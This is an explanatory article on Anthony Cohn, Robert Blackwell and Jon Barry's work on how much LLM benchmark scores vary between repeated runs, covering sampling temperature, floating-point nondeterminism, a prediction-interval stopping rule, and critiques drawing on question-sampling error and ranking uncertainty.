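# Anthony Cohn's work on reproducibility and uncertainty in LLM benchmark scores

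## Why does the same model get different scores on the same test, and how did Cohn come to study this?

In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024), Blackwell, Barry and Cohn measured how much a large language model's score varies when it repeats the same test. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produce text piece by piece from learned probabilities, so the same model can get different scores on identical questions. Few benchmark studies report any uncertainty, they noted, partly because repeating a test takes time and money. Their preprint covers six models and two tests of compass directions, and it proposes an inexpensive way to estimate the uncertainty in a score.

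Anthony Cohn is Professor of Automated Reasoning at the University of Leeds. He works on qualitative spatial reasoning, which deals with relations such as "inside", "touching" or "north of" without measuring distances or angles, and he co-developed one of the field's best-known formal systems, the Region Connection Calculus. The University of Leeds' *CV for Tony Cohn* also lists him as Foundation Models lead at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Robert Blackwell was also at the Turing in 2024 and was at Leeds by May 2026. In 2024 Jon Barry worked at the Centre for Environment, Fisheries and Aquaculture Science, a British government marine laboratory.

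The compass tests grew out of Cohn's own field. Cohn and Blackwell (2026), in *QSTRBench*, trace this work back to a study in which Cohn asked ChatGPT-4 about the Region Connection Calculus. In 2024 they published a set of questions about compass directions, which the preprint reuses. Each question has one right answer and no human marks the responses, so any change in the score comes from the model and the service that runs it.

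One of those questions is "You are watching the sun set. Which direction are you facing?" The testers' program sends it to the model with an instruction to reply only with north, south, east or west. It does this through an API (application programming interface), the channel by which software sends prompts to a hosted model and receives its answers. The answer "west" scores 1, and anything else scores 0. The smaller of the two tests has 100 such questions. A fixed set of questions like this is a benchmark, one complete pass through it is a run, and the share of correct answers in a run is the benchmark score, so 84 correct answers out of 100 give a score of 0.84. The program can also send two settings, where the model accepts them. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next piece of text. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and testers fix it in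 the hope of getting the same output twice.

### The random draw

A language model reads and writes tokens, chunks of text that average about four characters in English, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide. At each step the model computes a number $z_i$ for every token it could write next, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities. With temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

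$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that after the sunset question "west" has a value of 2, "east" has a value of 1, and every other token has a negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of "west" and "east" are 0.73 and 0.27. At 0.5, they are 0.88 and 0.12. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "west" approaches 1, so software implements a temperature of zero by always choosing the top token.

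At any higher temperature, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and, in this example, writes "west" if the number is below 0.73. If a model has similar odds of answering correctly on ten questions out of a hundred, and always gets the other ninety right, it will get about seven of the ten in a typical run, but five or nine in others. Its score will then vary around 0.97, mostly between 0.95 and 0.99, though the model has not changed.

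A fixed seed prevents this on a single machine that does one thing at a time, because the same seed yields the same sequence of random numbers. Blackwell and colleagues pointed out that a cloud service spreads its work over many processors that finish in an unpredictable order, which makes it hard to give each request the same random numbers as before.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but on a shared service the arithmetic that produces the values $z_i$ can still come out slightly differently from one request to the next.

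Computers store these values as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Because the computer rounds after each addition, the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1000, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. Adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Computers usually keep more digits than this, but bfloat16, a common format for running LLMs, stores only two or three. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He shows that adding the same eight numbers in shuffled order produced 102 different totals, although their true sum is zero.

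Usually none of this changes the output, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But when "west" and "east" have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can swap their order. In a long answer, the swap also affects what follows, because the model generates each word based on the ones before it.

The order of addition can change even when the prompt stays the same. Blackwell and colleagues listed parallel execution and differences in floating-point arithmetic among the causes, and added that shared cloud infrastructure may mix different kinds of hardware. Their one piece of suggestive evidence came from the only model of their six that didn't run in the cloud. This model, a small Llama 3 from Meta, ran on a Mac and gave identical results every time once they had fixed the seed. They attributed this to the absence of distributed parallel processing.

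Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputes that sort of explanation. Horace He repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU), which runs thousands of operations at once, and every result matched to the last bit. The order in which processor cores finish affects a sum only if each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes. The computation that takes an LLM from a prompt to its next token usually has no such step, so a server given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same outputs.

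The set of requests, however, is never the same. A server processes prompts that arrive at about the same time together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the software divides up each sum. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each row into pieces, sums them on separate cores and then combines the results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on traffic from other customers, which individual users cannot see or control, so the outcome looks random to them. The effect would appear on ordinary processors too.

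To measure how much the answers vary, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a large open model from the Qwen3 family, asking for 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". He then replaced the routines whose order of addition depended on batch size with versions that keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

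This is strong evidence for the batching explanation on that server, because removing the supposed cause removed the variation. It is weaker evidence about scores. Queens is in New York City, so a marker would have accepted both versions, and in a benchmark with one-word answers, a changed token has little later text to affect. Evidence on accuracy comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 NeurIPS conference paper, which reports that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change a model's responses. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the steps that follow and alter the final answer.

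The behaviour of the Llama model on the Mac fits He's account at least as well as the preprint's, because a model on one person's computer serves no other users and its batch size stays the same. The disagreement doesn't affect the preprint's measurements of how much scores vary. It matters for the remedy, because engineers can make the order of addition independent of the batch without giving up parallel hardware.

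### Whether anyone now offers repeatable answers

The remedy slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab timed it on a smaller Qwen model running on a single GPU. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after some tuning.

Two widely used open-source servers, SGLang and vLLM, have since adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of the problem, and describes a repeatable mode for SGLang that builds on He's work. vLLM has a switch for the same purpose. Its *Batch Invariance* page still labels the feature as beta and warns that it may reduce speed, but lists dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-R1, several sizes of Qwen3 and OpenAI's two open models. With the switch on and the seed fixed,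 outputs should repeat even at a temperature of 0.7.

All of this helps people who run open models themselves, but customers of closed commercial models have no such guarantee. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero, both on its own service and on other companies' clouds. OpenAI describes outputs with a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic", and supplies a "system fingerprint" with each answer so that users can tell when it has changed something on its side. Even a matching seed and fingerprint do not ensure the same answer, according to Microsoft's *Reproducible output* page for Azure, the cloud service used to run the preprint's OpenAI models.

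Some vendors have restricted or removed the temperature and seed settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards return an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default, and a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5 models appear to accept only the default temperature of 1, judging by an error message that a user posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* on the company's forum. Another user there reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI has deprecated the seed setting and left it out of its newer interface. Blackwell and colleagues had recommended temperature zero and a fixed seed as the sensible default for testing. Testers can't follow that advice on models like these, so repeated runs are the main way left to learn how much a score varies.

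Repeated runs would be useful even if every vendor made runs exactly repeatable, because fixing the seed at an ordinary temperature reproduces only one of many possible results, and that result's score may be high by chance.

### The earlier argument about reporting

Cohn's concern with how researchers report scores predates the preprint. In April 2023, he and 15 co-authors published a policy article in *Science*, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023). They argued that a single overall figure hides where a system fails, and that researchers rarely publish the detailed results that would let others find out.

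Their leading example was a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. If someone tested the same program only on light-skinned faces, its accuracy would rise, though its ability would be the same. An overall score also reflects unstated judgements about what matters. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, gives a task about understanding sports the same weight in its overall score as one about causal reasoning.

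Detailed results can also show that a system succeeds for the wrong reason. One image classifier that seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses had learned to use backgrounds and watermarks. Detailed results can also show where people still do better. An AI system for breast cancer screening outperformed six radiologists overall, yet missed several cancers that all six had caught. To examine cases like these, outsiders need instance-level results, which record the system's answer to every question. Burnell and colleagues cited a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. They blamed a culture of leaderboards, tight page limits at conferences, and researchers' fear that others would find flaws in their systems or publish first.

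The article set out four guidelines:

1. Break performance down by the features of a problem that are likely to affect it, and explain any decision to combine results into one figure.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each question with its features.
3. Publish every recorded result for each system on each question.
4. Publish the test questions too, with their labels, so that others can do further analysis.

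The authors conceded that labelling questions takes a lot of work, and that anyone who slices data finely enough will find patterns that are due only to chance. They thought large, varied tests and features chosen in advance could deal with the second problem.

Cohn was blunter in the University of Leeds press release, *More transparency needed about merits of AI*. He spoke of "many, often exaggerated, claims made about the performance of AI systems" and of "alleged progress" towards artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He said it had become much more important to understand what progress a new system really represents, and that without more openness people might trust a system when they shouldn't.

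The *Science* article contains little about chance in the answers themselves. It recommends reporting separate results for each run in certain cases, such as when researchers tune a system's settings, but otherwise treats a system's success or failure on a question as a settled fact that researchers should publish. An LLM, however, may get a question right one day and wrong the next. Blackwell and colleagues cited the article as a call for reproducibility and studied how many times to repeat a test and what to report afterwards, which the article had left open.

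## How does the method measure the variation, and what did it find?

To find out how many runs a tester needs, Blackwell and colleagues gave each of their six models the two compass tests up to 30 times, under two settings, and tracked how quickly the average score settled. They then proposed a formula for the uncertainty in that average and a rule for when to stop repeating a test.

The paper by Blackwell and colleagues appeared in October 2024, with a revision in June 2025, and its publication status is slightly unclear. The University of Leeds repository describes it as a preprint that may not have had formal peer review. Barry's institute lists it under NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference, but gives no identifier for a published version. Cohn and Blackwell still cited it as a preprint in May 2026, so the conference listing is probably a mistake or left over from a submission.

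### The two tests

Both tests, which the preprint calls Small and Large, come from Cohn and Blackwell's *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2024). For Small, they drafted 100 simple questions with ChatGPT, corrected them, and balanced them so that north, south, east and west are each the right answer equally often. The sunset question is one of these. Another is which way you are facing if the South Pole is behind you. By their count, 16 questions need only knowledge of the world and 84 need some simple reasoning.

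Large has 5,760 questions, which a program generated from six templates. In one template, someone is "walking south along the east shore of a lake", and the model has to name the direction of the lake, which is west. Other templates replace the lake with a park, a road or an island, or make the walker turn round. The program fills each template with every combination of eight compass directions, two directions of travel for each, ten ways of travelling (from walking to unicycling) and six grammatical persons (from "I am" to "they are"). There are eight possible answers, so random guessing would score 0.125.

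The road template is ambiguous. Someone is on the south side of a road that runs east to west, and the question is in which direction the road is. The intended answer is north, but Cohn and Blackwell acknowledged that a reader could take the question to be about which way the road runs. When they first tried Large on eight models, all eight got the same 628 questions wrong, and 368 of those were about the road. This affects a measurement of ability more than one of variation, because a question that a model always gets wrong adds nothing to the differences between its runs.

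For the preprint, the team tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, all in versions from the first half of 2024. They ran each model first with the vendor's default settings, then with the temperature at 0 and the seed at 123 (Claude has no seed setting). They asked every question in a fresh chat. Thirty runs of Large require 172,800 prompts, and because of practical limits the team ran Claude only about 20 times on that test and Gemini only a handful of times.

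### From runs to an interval

Let $q$ be the number of questions and $n$ the number of runs, and let $X_{i,j}$ be 1 if the model gets question $i$ right in run $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The score of run $j$ and the average over all runs are

$$\bar{x}_j = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} X_{i,j} \qquad\qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bar{x}_j$$

Now suppose that somebody repeats the experiment with $n'$ runs of their own. The prediction interval for their average is

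$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{s^2}{n'}}$$

The remaining symbols mean the following:

- $s$ is the standard deviation of the run scores, a measure of how far a typical run falls from the average.
- $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the new average lands outside the interval. The authors use 0.05, which gives a 95% interval.
- $t$ is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, taken at the point that leaves a probability of $\alpha/2$ in each tail. It is large when there are few runs, because a few runs give only a rough idea of $s$. For two runs it is 12.71, for three 4.30, and for thirty 2.05.

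$s$ is the ordinary sample standard deviation of the individual run scores, as the authors' published Python code confirms. In the text, they call it the standard deviation of $\bar{x}$, which a statistician might take to mean the standard error of the average, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

The square root contains two terms because both averages are subject to chance. The tester's average varies around the model's long-run average with variance $s^2/n$, and the newcomer's varies around it with variance $s^2/n'$. The variance of the gap between the two averages is the sum of these variances.

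A confidence interval keeps only the first term and estimates where the model's long-run average lies. Blackwell and colleagues wanted to know whether a score would reproduce, so they chose a prediction interval, which estimates where somebody else's result will fall. They set $n'$ equal to $n$, so the interval applies to another team's average if that team repeats the experiment exactly, with the same number of runs. This turns the square root into $s\sqrt{2/n}$ and makes the interval about 1.41 times as wide as the confidence interval.

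To decide when to stop, the tester adds runs one at a time and recalculates the interval after each run until its full width falls below a chosen threshold. The authors suggest a threshold of 0.01, or one percentage point, and recommend reporting the result as the average plus or minus the margin.

### A worked example

In a 2026 result from QSTRBench, Cohn and Blackwell's later spatial reasoning benchmark, GPT-5.2 answered 1,659, 1,666 and 1,663 of 1,806 questions correctly in three runs at high reasoning effort.

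1. The three scores are 0.9186, 0.9225 and 0.9208, and their average is 0.921.
2. The standard deviation is about 3.5 questions, which gives $s$ = 0.0019 as a share of 1,806.
3. For three runs, $t$ = 4.30 and $\sqrt{2/3}$ = 0.816.
4. The margin is 4.30 × 0.0019 × 0.816, or about 0.007.

The result is therefore 0.921 ± 0.007. The full width is about 0.014, so three runs are not enough to meet the 0.01 target, even though the best and worst runs were only seven questions apart. A confidence interval from the same three runs would have met the target, with a width of just under 0.01. For someone planning to run the test only once ($n'$ = 1), the margin would be about 0.010 instead of 0.007.

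A fourth run would probably have been enough. If $s$ stayed the same, the width would fall to about 0.009, mostly because $t$ drops from 4.30 to 3.18. Cohn and Blackwell put the cost of one run of this model at $77.28.

Solving the formula for $s$ gives the largest value that meets the 0.01 target for a given number of runs. The last two columns convert that limit to a number of questions on each compass test.

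| Runs | $t$ | Largest $s$ | On Small (of 100) | On Large (of 5,760) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.0014 | 0.14 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 0.0022 | 0.22 | 13 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.0049 | 0.49 | 28 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.0076 | 0.76 | 44 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.0095 | 0.95 | 55 |

With two runs, a model can pass on Large only if its scores differ by at most three questions out of 5,760. On Small, a difference of one question between the runs changes the score by 0.01, which is enough to make $s$ too big. Before the seventh run, a model can pass on Small only if every run has produced the same score.

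### What the six models did

The next table shows each model's average score and, after the semicolon, the number of runs it took to bring the width below 0.01.

| Model | Small, default | Small, temperature 0 | Large, default | Large, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87; over 30 | 0.87; 2 | 0.55; 11 | 0.59; 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94; 21 | 0.93; 11 | 0.43; 3 | 0.42; 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93; 2 | 0.94; 2 | 0.74; 3 | 0.74; 2 |
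| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.92; 18 | 0.92; 2 | 0.42; 2 | 0.42; 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94; 10 | 0.94; 2 | 0.43; 4 | 0.43; 2 |
| Llama 3, small | 0.74; over 30 | 0.75; 2 | 0.20; 3 | 0.21; 2 |

At default settings, most models' scores on Small varied more than leaderboard readers usually allow for. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 30 runs ranged from 0.83 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.018. With that much variation, reaching the target would take roughly 100 runs. The small Llama ranged from 0.72 to 0.77. The four stronger models each varied by no more than two or three questions, but the gaps between them were just as small, so a single run of each could have ranked them in almost any order.

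Blackwell and colleagues report that, at default settings, all six models needed fewer runs on Large than on Small. In their own figure, however, Claude needed two runs on Small and three on Large. This is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because Claude's first two runs on Small happened to agree and its later scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.95.

The reason a longer test is steadier is that lucky and unlucky answers have more chance to cancel out. If a model gets question $i$ right with probability $p_i$, and its answers vary independently, the standard deviation of its score is

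$$s = \frac{1}{q}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{q} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to $s$. In the earlier example, where the model's answers vary on ten questions in 100, with a probability of 0.73 on each, $s$ is 0.014 and the tester needs more than 60 runs. With the same share of varying answers on 5,760 questions, $s$ is 0.0018 and four runs are enough. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, $s$ fell by a smaller factor, from 0.018 on Small to 0.005 on Large, presumably because Large is harder and the model's answers vary on a bigger share of its questions.

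Fewer runs of a longer benchmark can still cost more. GPT-4o needed 21 runs of Small, or 2,100 prompts, but only 3 runs of Large, or 17,280 prompts. The finding helps testers who already have a long benchmark, since a few repeats will do, but it is not a reason to lengthen a benchmark to save money on repeats.

Setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the seed never increased the number of runs needed, and usually reduced it. With these settings, three runs or fewer met the target in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test, while GPT-4o on Small needed eleven runs. Cohn and his co-authors therefore advise that more than three runs are rarely necessary at these settings. However, a model can also meet the target early by luck. GPT-3.5 Turbo on Small did so after two matching runs, but its later scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.88.

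No combination of settings made every model deterministic. Both OpenAI models still varied on both tests at temperature 0. The small Llama on the Mac was exactly repeatable, and several other models came close. For example, Claude's first two runs of Large at temperature 0 had a margin of ±0.003, a difference of two questions in 5,760.

The settings can also change the average score. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.55 on Large at its defaults and 0.59 at temperature 0, a gain of about 230 questions and far more than either interval allows for. The other five models' scores changed by 0.01 or less. Cohn and Blackwell had already found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on Large fell as they raised the temperature from 0 towards 2, where the server returned so many errors that testing became impractical. A score for this model therefore means little without the temperature.

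Even three runs can cost too much with an expensive model. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*, Cohn and Blackwell (2025) paid about $458 to run OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on Large once. They could not afford to repeat the run, so they could not calculate $s$ or an interval. They estimated that one run of the more expensive o1-pro would cost about $4,600, and left it out.

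### The same model from two hosts

Blackwell and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on Small 90 times through Azure and 90 times through OpenAI's own service, with the temperature at 0 and the seed at 123. The average was 0.833 on Azure and 0.840 on OpenAI's service.

They compared the two hosts with a two-sample t-test, which divides the gap between two averages by the gap that chance would typically produce. The result was $t$ = 2.51 and $p$ = 0.013, meaning that if the hosts were the same, a gap at least this large would occur about 13 times in 1,000. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

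The difference is also tiny, at less than one question in 100. The test could detect it only because 90 runs are enough to estimate an average to within a few thousandths. Judging from the published figures, the standard deviation within each set of runs is roughly 0.02, so a tester with three runs from each host would have had a margin of error of about ±0.07 and missed the difference.

In the main experiment, the same model averaged 0.87 on the same test, also on Azure and with the same temperature and seed. The difference between that score and 0.833 is about five times the gap between the two hosts, and the authors do not explain it. Scores in the main experiment also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Something other than the choice of host evidently changed between the two experiments, perhaps the date or an update to the service, and it could also have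 contributed to the gap between the hosts. The comparison is decent evidence that identical settings do not guarantee identical scores, but weaker evidence that the choice of host caused the difference.

Later work suggests that the host does matter somewhat. In 2025 Cohn and Blackwell again found slightly different accuracy on the two services, this time on Large and for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. In 2026 they tried several times to get xAI's Grok 4 to answer one question through the reseller OpenRouter, but could not, and had to send the question to xAI directly.

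### What to document

A reader can only make sense of discrepancies like these if the tester has recorded more than the model's name. When the team wrote the preprint, at least five versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo were available, and Azure could be set to update a model automatically. Cohn and Blackwell had measured a 43% rise in accuracy on Large between the June 2023 and January 2024 versions. For their own experiments, they use Blackwell's program Golem, which logs every request to a model and every response.

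Blackwell and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a benchmark score to state:

- the size of the benchmark
- the model
- its exact version
- the API that served it
- the parameters, such as temperature and seed
- the number of runs
- the date of the experiment
- the method used to quantify the uncertainty

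## What does the interval leave out?

The interval describes how closely a score will repeat on the same questions. Most people who look up a benchmark score want to know how well the model handles questions of that kind, including ones not in the test, and the interval is usually much too narrow for that purpose.

### Question-sampling error

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question, and can answer 84% of all the simple compass questions that anyone might write. If two people each draw 100 questions from that pool, one of them will probably draw more of the questions the model can answer, so their scores will differ although the model has behaved identically. This is question-sampling error. With $q$ independent questions and a true success rate of $p$, about 95% of scores fall within

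$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q}}$$

For a rate of 0.84 and 100 questions, the margin is about ±0.07. Its full width of 0.14 is fourteen times the 0.01 target in the preprint's rule. Yet this model would meet that target after two runs, with a margin of zero, because its runs never differ. The mismatch is smaller on a longer test. GPT-5.2's score of 0.921 on 1,806 questions would have a margin of ±0.012 if the questions were independent, compared with ±0.007 from the preprint's formula.

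More runs can't remove this error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why by splitting the variance of an average score into two parts. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gets question $i$ right, and $n$ is the number of runs, then

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{q}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n}\right)$$

$\text{Var}(p_i)$ reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model, and repeating the test doesn't change it. Only the run-to-run part shrinks as $n$ grows. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, averaged 0.87 on the 100-question test at default settings, with a standard deviation of 0.018 between runs. After 30 runs, the preprint's margin is about ±0.01. Including uncertainty from the choice of questions widens the margin to ±0.056, and even unlimited runs would barely change that.

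Blackwell and colleagues would probably reply that they set out to measure the "reproducibility of benchmark scores", not ability. That reply has some force. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts that run-to-run variation is all that matters when the aim is to measure performance on a particular set of questions, as in a driving theory test with a published list. Treating the 100 compass questions as a sample from a larger pool is also a convenient fiction, since nobody drew them at random.

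But few people care about those 100 questions for their own sake. The preprint opens with vendors' competing claims about performance and describes right-or-wrong questions as a way to test a model's specific capabilities. A reader who sees 0.87 ± 0.01 in that context will take the margin to apply to the capability, but a margin for the capability would have to be more than five times as wide.

### Error bars that count the questions

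Miller's basic recommendation is to report the standard error across questions, using each question's average if the tester has asked it more than once. He adds a correction for questions that come in groups. A model that misreads a passage of text is likely to get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage carry less information than ten on separate passages. If $x_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$, the corrected standard error is

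$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{q^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(x_{i,c}-\bar{x})(x_{j,c}-\bar{x})}$$

The added term is large when scores within a group rise and fall together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error.

It could matter even more for the preprint's longer test. The 5,760 questions describe only 96 different spatial situations, each in 60 versions that vary the grammatical person and the way of travelling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74, and its first two runs at temperature 0 gave a margin of ±0.003. Treating all 5,760 questions as independent gives ±0.011. If the model got either all 60 versions of each situation right or all of them wrong, the margin would be about ±0.09. The true margin is somewhere between ±0.011 and ±0.09, but the published averages are not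 enough to calculate it.

Much of the question-sampling error cancels when two models are compared on the same questions. The tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error of the differences. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, so it has less effect on the gap between them. This method requires instance-level results, meaning every model's answer to every question, which Cohn and his co-authors had asked for in *Science*.

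The preprint's advice to repeat a test is better suited to comparisons of this kind than to putting a margin of error on one model's ability. Wang measured both sources of noise across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, after pairing, run-to-run noise is typically the larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant in an ordinary comparison. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

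Even with pairing, short tests detect only large differences. Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true gap of three points 80% of the time, under reasonable assumptions about how much two models agree. Under the same assumptions, a 100-question test can reliably detect a gap of about nine points. The four stronger models in the preprint were within two points of each other on the 100-question test.

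The preprint recommends lowering the temperature to reduce noise, but Miller also advises against this. Suppose that on a true-or-false test at temperature 1, a model's probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, the model always gets the questions above 0.5 right and those below it wrong. Repeated runs then match exactly, but $\text{Var}(p_i)$ rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the part of the variance that repeats can't remove triples. Wang saw the same trade-off in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the model's answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Temperature 0 makes scores easier to reproduce, as the preprint says, but it doesn't make them a better measure of ability.

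### Why the usual formula fails on short tests

The standard error is also unreliable when there are few questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of test results from models whose true ability they knew, and counted how often the intervals contained it. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true ability 92.5% of the time, and less often on shorter tests. If a model gets every question right, $p(1-p)$ is zero and so is the margin of error, even on a test with three questions.

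Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The first is the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half and never has zero width. For 84 correct answers out of 100 it runs from 0.76 to 0.90, and for a perfect 100 it runs from 0.96 to 1. The second is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every level of ability as equally likely and updates on the results. After 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(85, 17) distribution. For grouped questions on a short test, they found Miller's correction unreliable too, and again favour a Bayesian model.

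### Overdispersion and uncertain rankings

More elaborate statistical models account for both repeated runs and differences between questions. The Rasch model, long used in educational testing, gives each LLM an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$, and sets the probability of a right answer at $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$. Repeated attempts are then independent, like coin tosses, so at a probability of 0.5, ten attempts should all succeed or all fail only about once in 500 cases.

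Real results are often more extreme than that, which statisticians call overdispersion. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper by Buran and Čadek, adds one parameter for how much the probability varies around the Rasch value. This fitted the data markedly better on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a test of AI agents that use software tools. The order of the agents barely changed (the correlation was at least 0.995), but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, also found that repeated attempts agreed more than coin tosses would. Ten attempts at one question therefore provide less evidence about a model's general ability than ten independent results would.

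A ranking can also be stable when the data only weakly support it. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculated a range of plausible ranks for each of 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They used 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. The models separated cleanly when they treated each answer as an independent observation, but the ranges overlapped when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects the test might have covered. In the second analysis, three models could each have ranked fourth. In virology, almost all the models were statistically tied.

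Changing the subject affected the rankings much more than changing the prompt. This is a limitation of the preprint, because both of its tests cover compass directions. Repeating the runs or adding more compass questions could not show how a model's ranking would change on another kind of spatial problem.

### The stopping rule

Even as a measure of repeatability, the interval can be too narrow, because the tester uses it to decide when to stop. With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from half the estimate $s$ to six times it. The multiplier $t$ accounts for this uncertainty if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance, but not if the tester checks after every run and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough, because the experiment is then more likely to end when the runs happen to agree.

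The model in the earlier example, whose answers to ten of the 100 questions vary between runs, needs more than 60 runs to meet the 0.01 target. But its first two scores will be identical about one time in five, and the tester will then stop and report a margin of zero. If another team also ran the test twice, its average would match the reported one only about 14% of the time, although the interval is supposed to contain it 95% of the time.

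Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. According to Gerrard and Larntz (1973), in *Sequential Estimation of the Mean with Prespecified Precision*, Charles Stein proposed a rule of this type in 1949, under which sampling continues until the ordinary interval is narrow enough. In 1965 Chow and Robbins gave conditions under which such intervals contain the true average as often as they should, but only as the target width shrinks towards zero and the number of observations grows without bound. Singham and Schruben (2012), in *Finite-Sample Performance of Absolute Precision Stopping Rules*, calculated that with finite samples and commonly used settings, the intervals usually contain the true average less often than they should, even when the data meet every assumption. Singham and Schruben also note that most practitioners start with more than two observations, to avoid stopping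 early.

These results are for confidence intervals and normally distributed data. The preprint uses wider prediction intervals, and scores on its short test change in steps of 0.01, so the size of the shortfall will differ. The rule does little harm when a model is nearly deterministic, as several were at temperature 0.

There are at least three ways to repair it:

- **Run a few more.** Norman Starr got his best results by requiring at least three observations and adding four more after the interval first became narrow enough.
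- **Estimate $s$ once.** In Stein's earlier two-stage method, the tester makes a fixed number of pilot runs, calculates from them how many runs the target requires, and does not revise that number. Mukhopadhyay and Chattopadhyay (2011), in *On Two-Stage Fixed-Width Confidence Interval Procedures for the Mean*, prove that for normal data the interval is right at least as often as promised. It can be expensive. If ten pilot runs gave an $s$ of 0.018, the preprint's target would require 133 runs.
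- **Use the individual answers.** Wang calculates the variance of the answers to each question and adds these up, instead of comparing a few overall scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the usual estimate was about 500 times as large.

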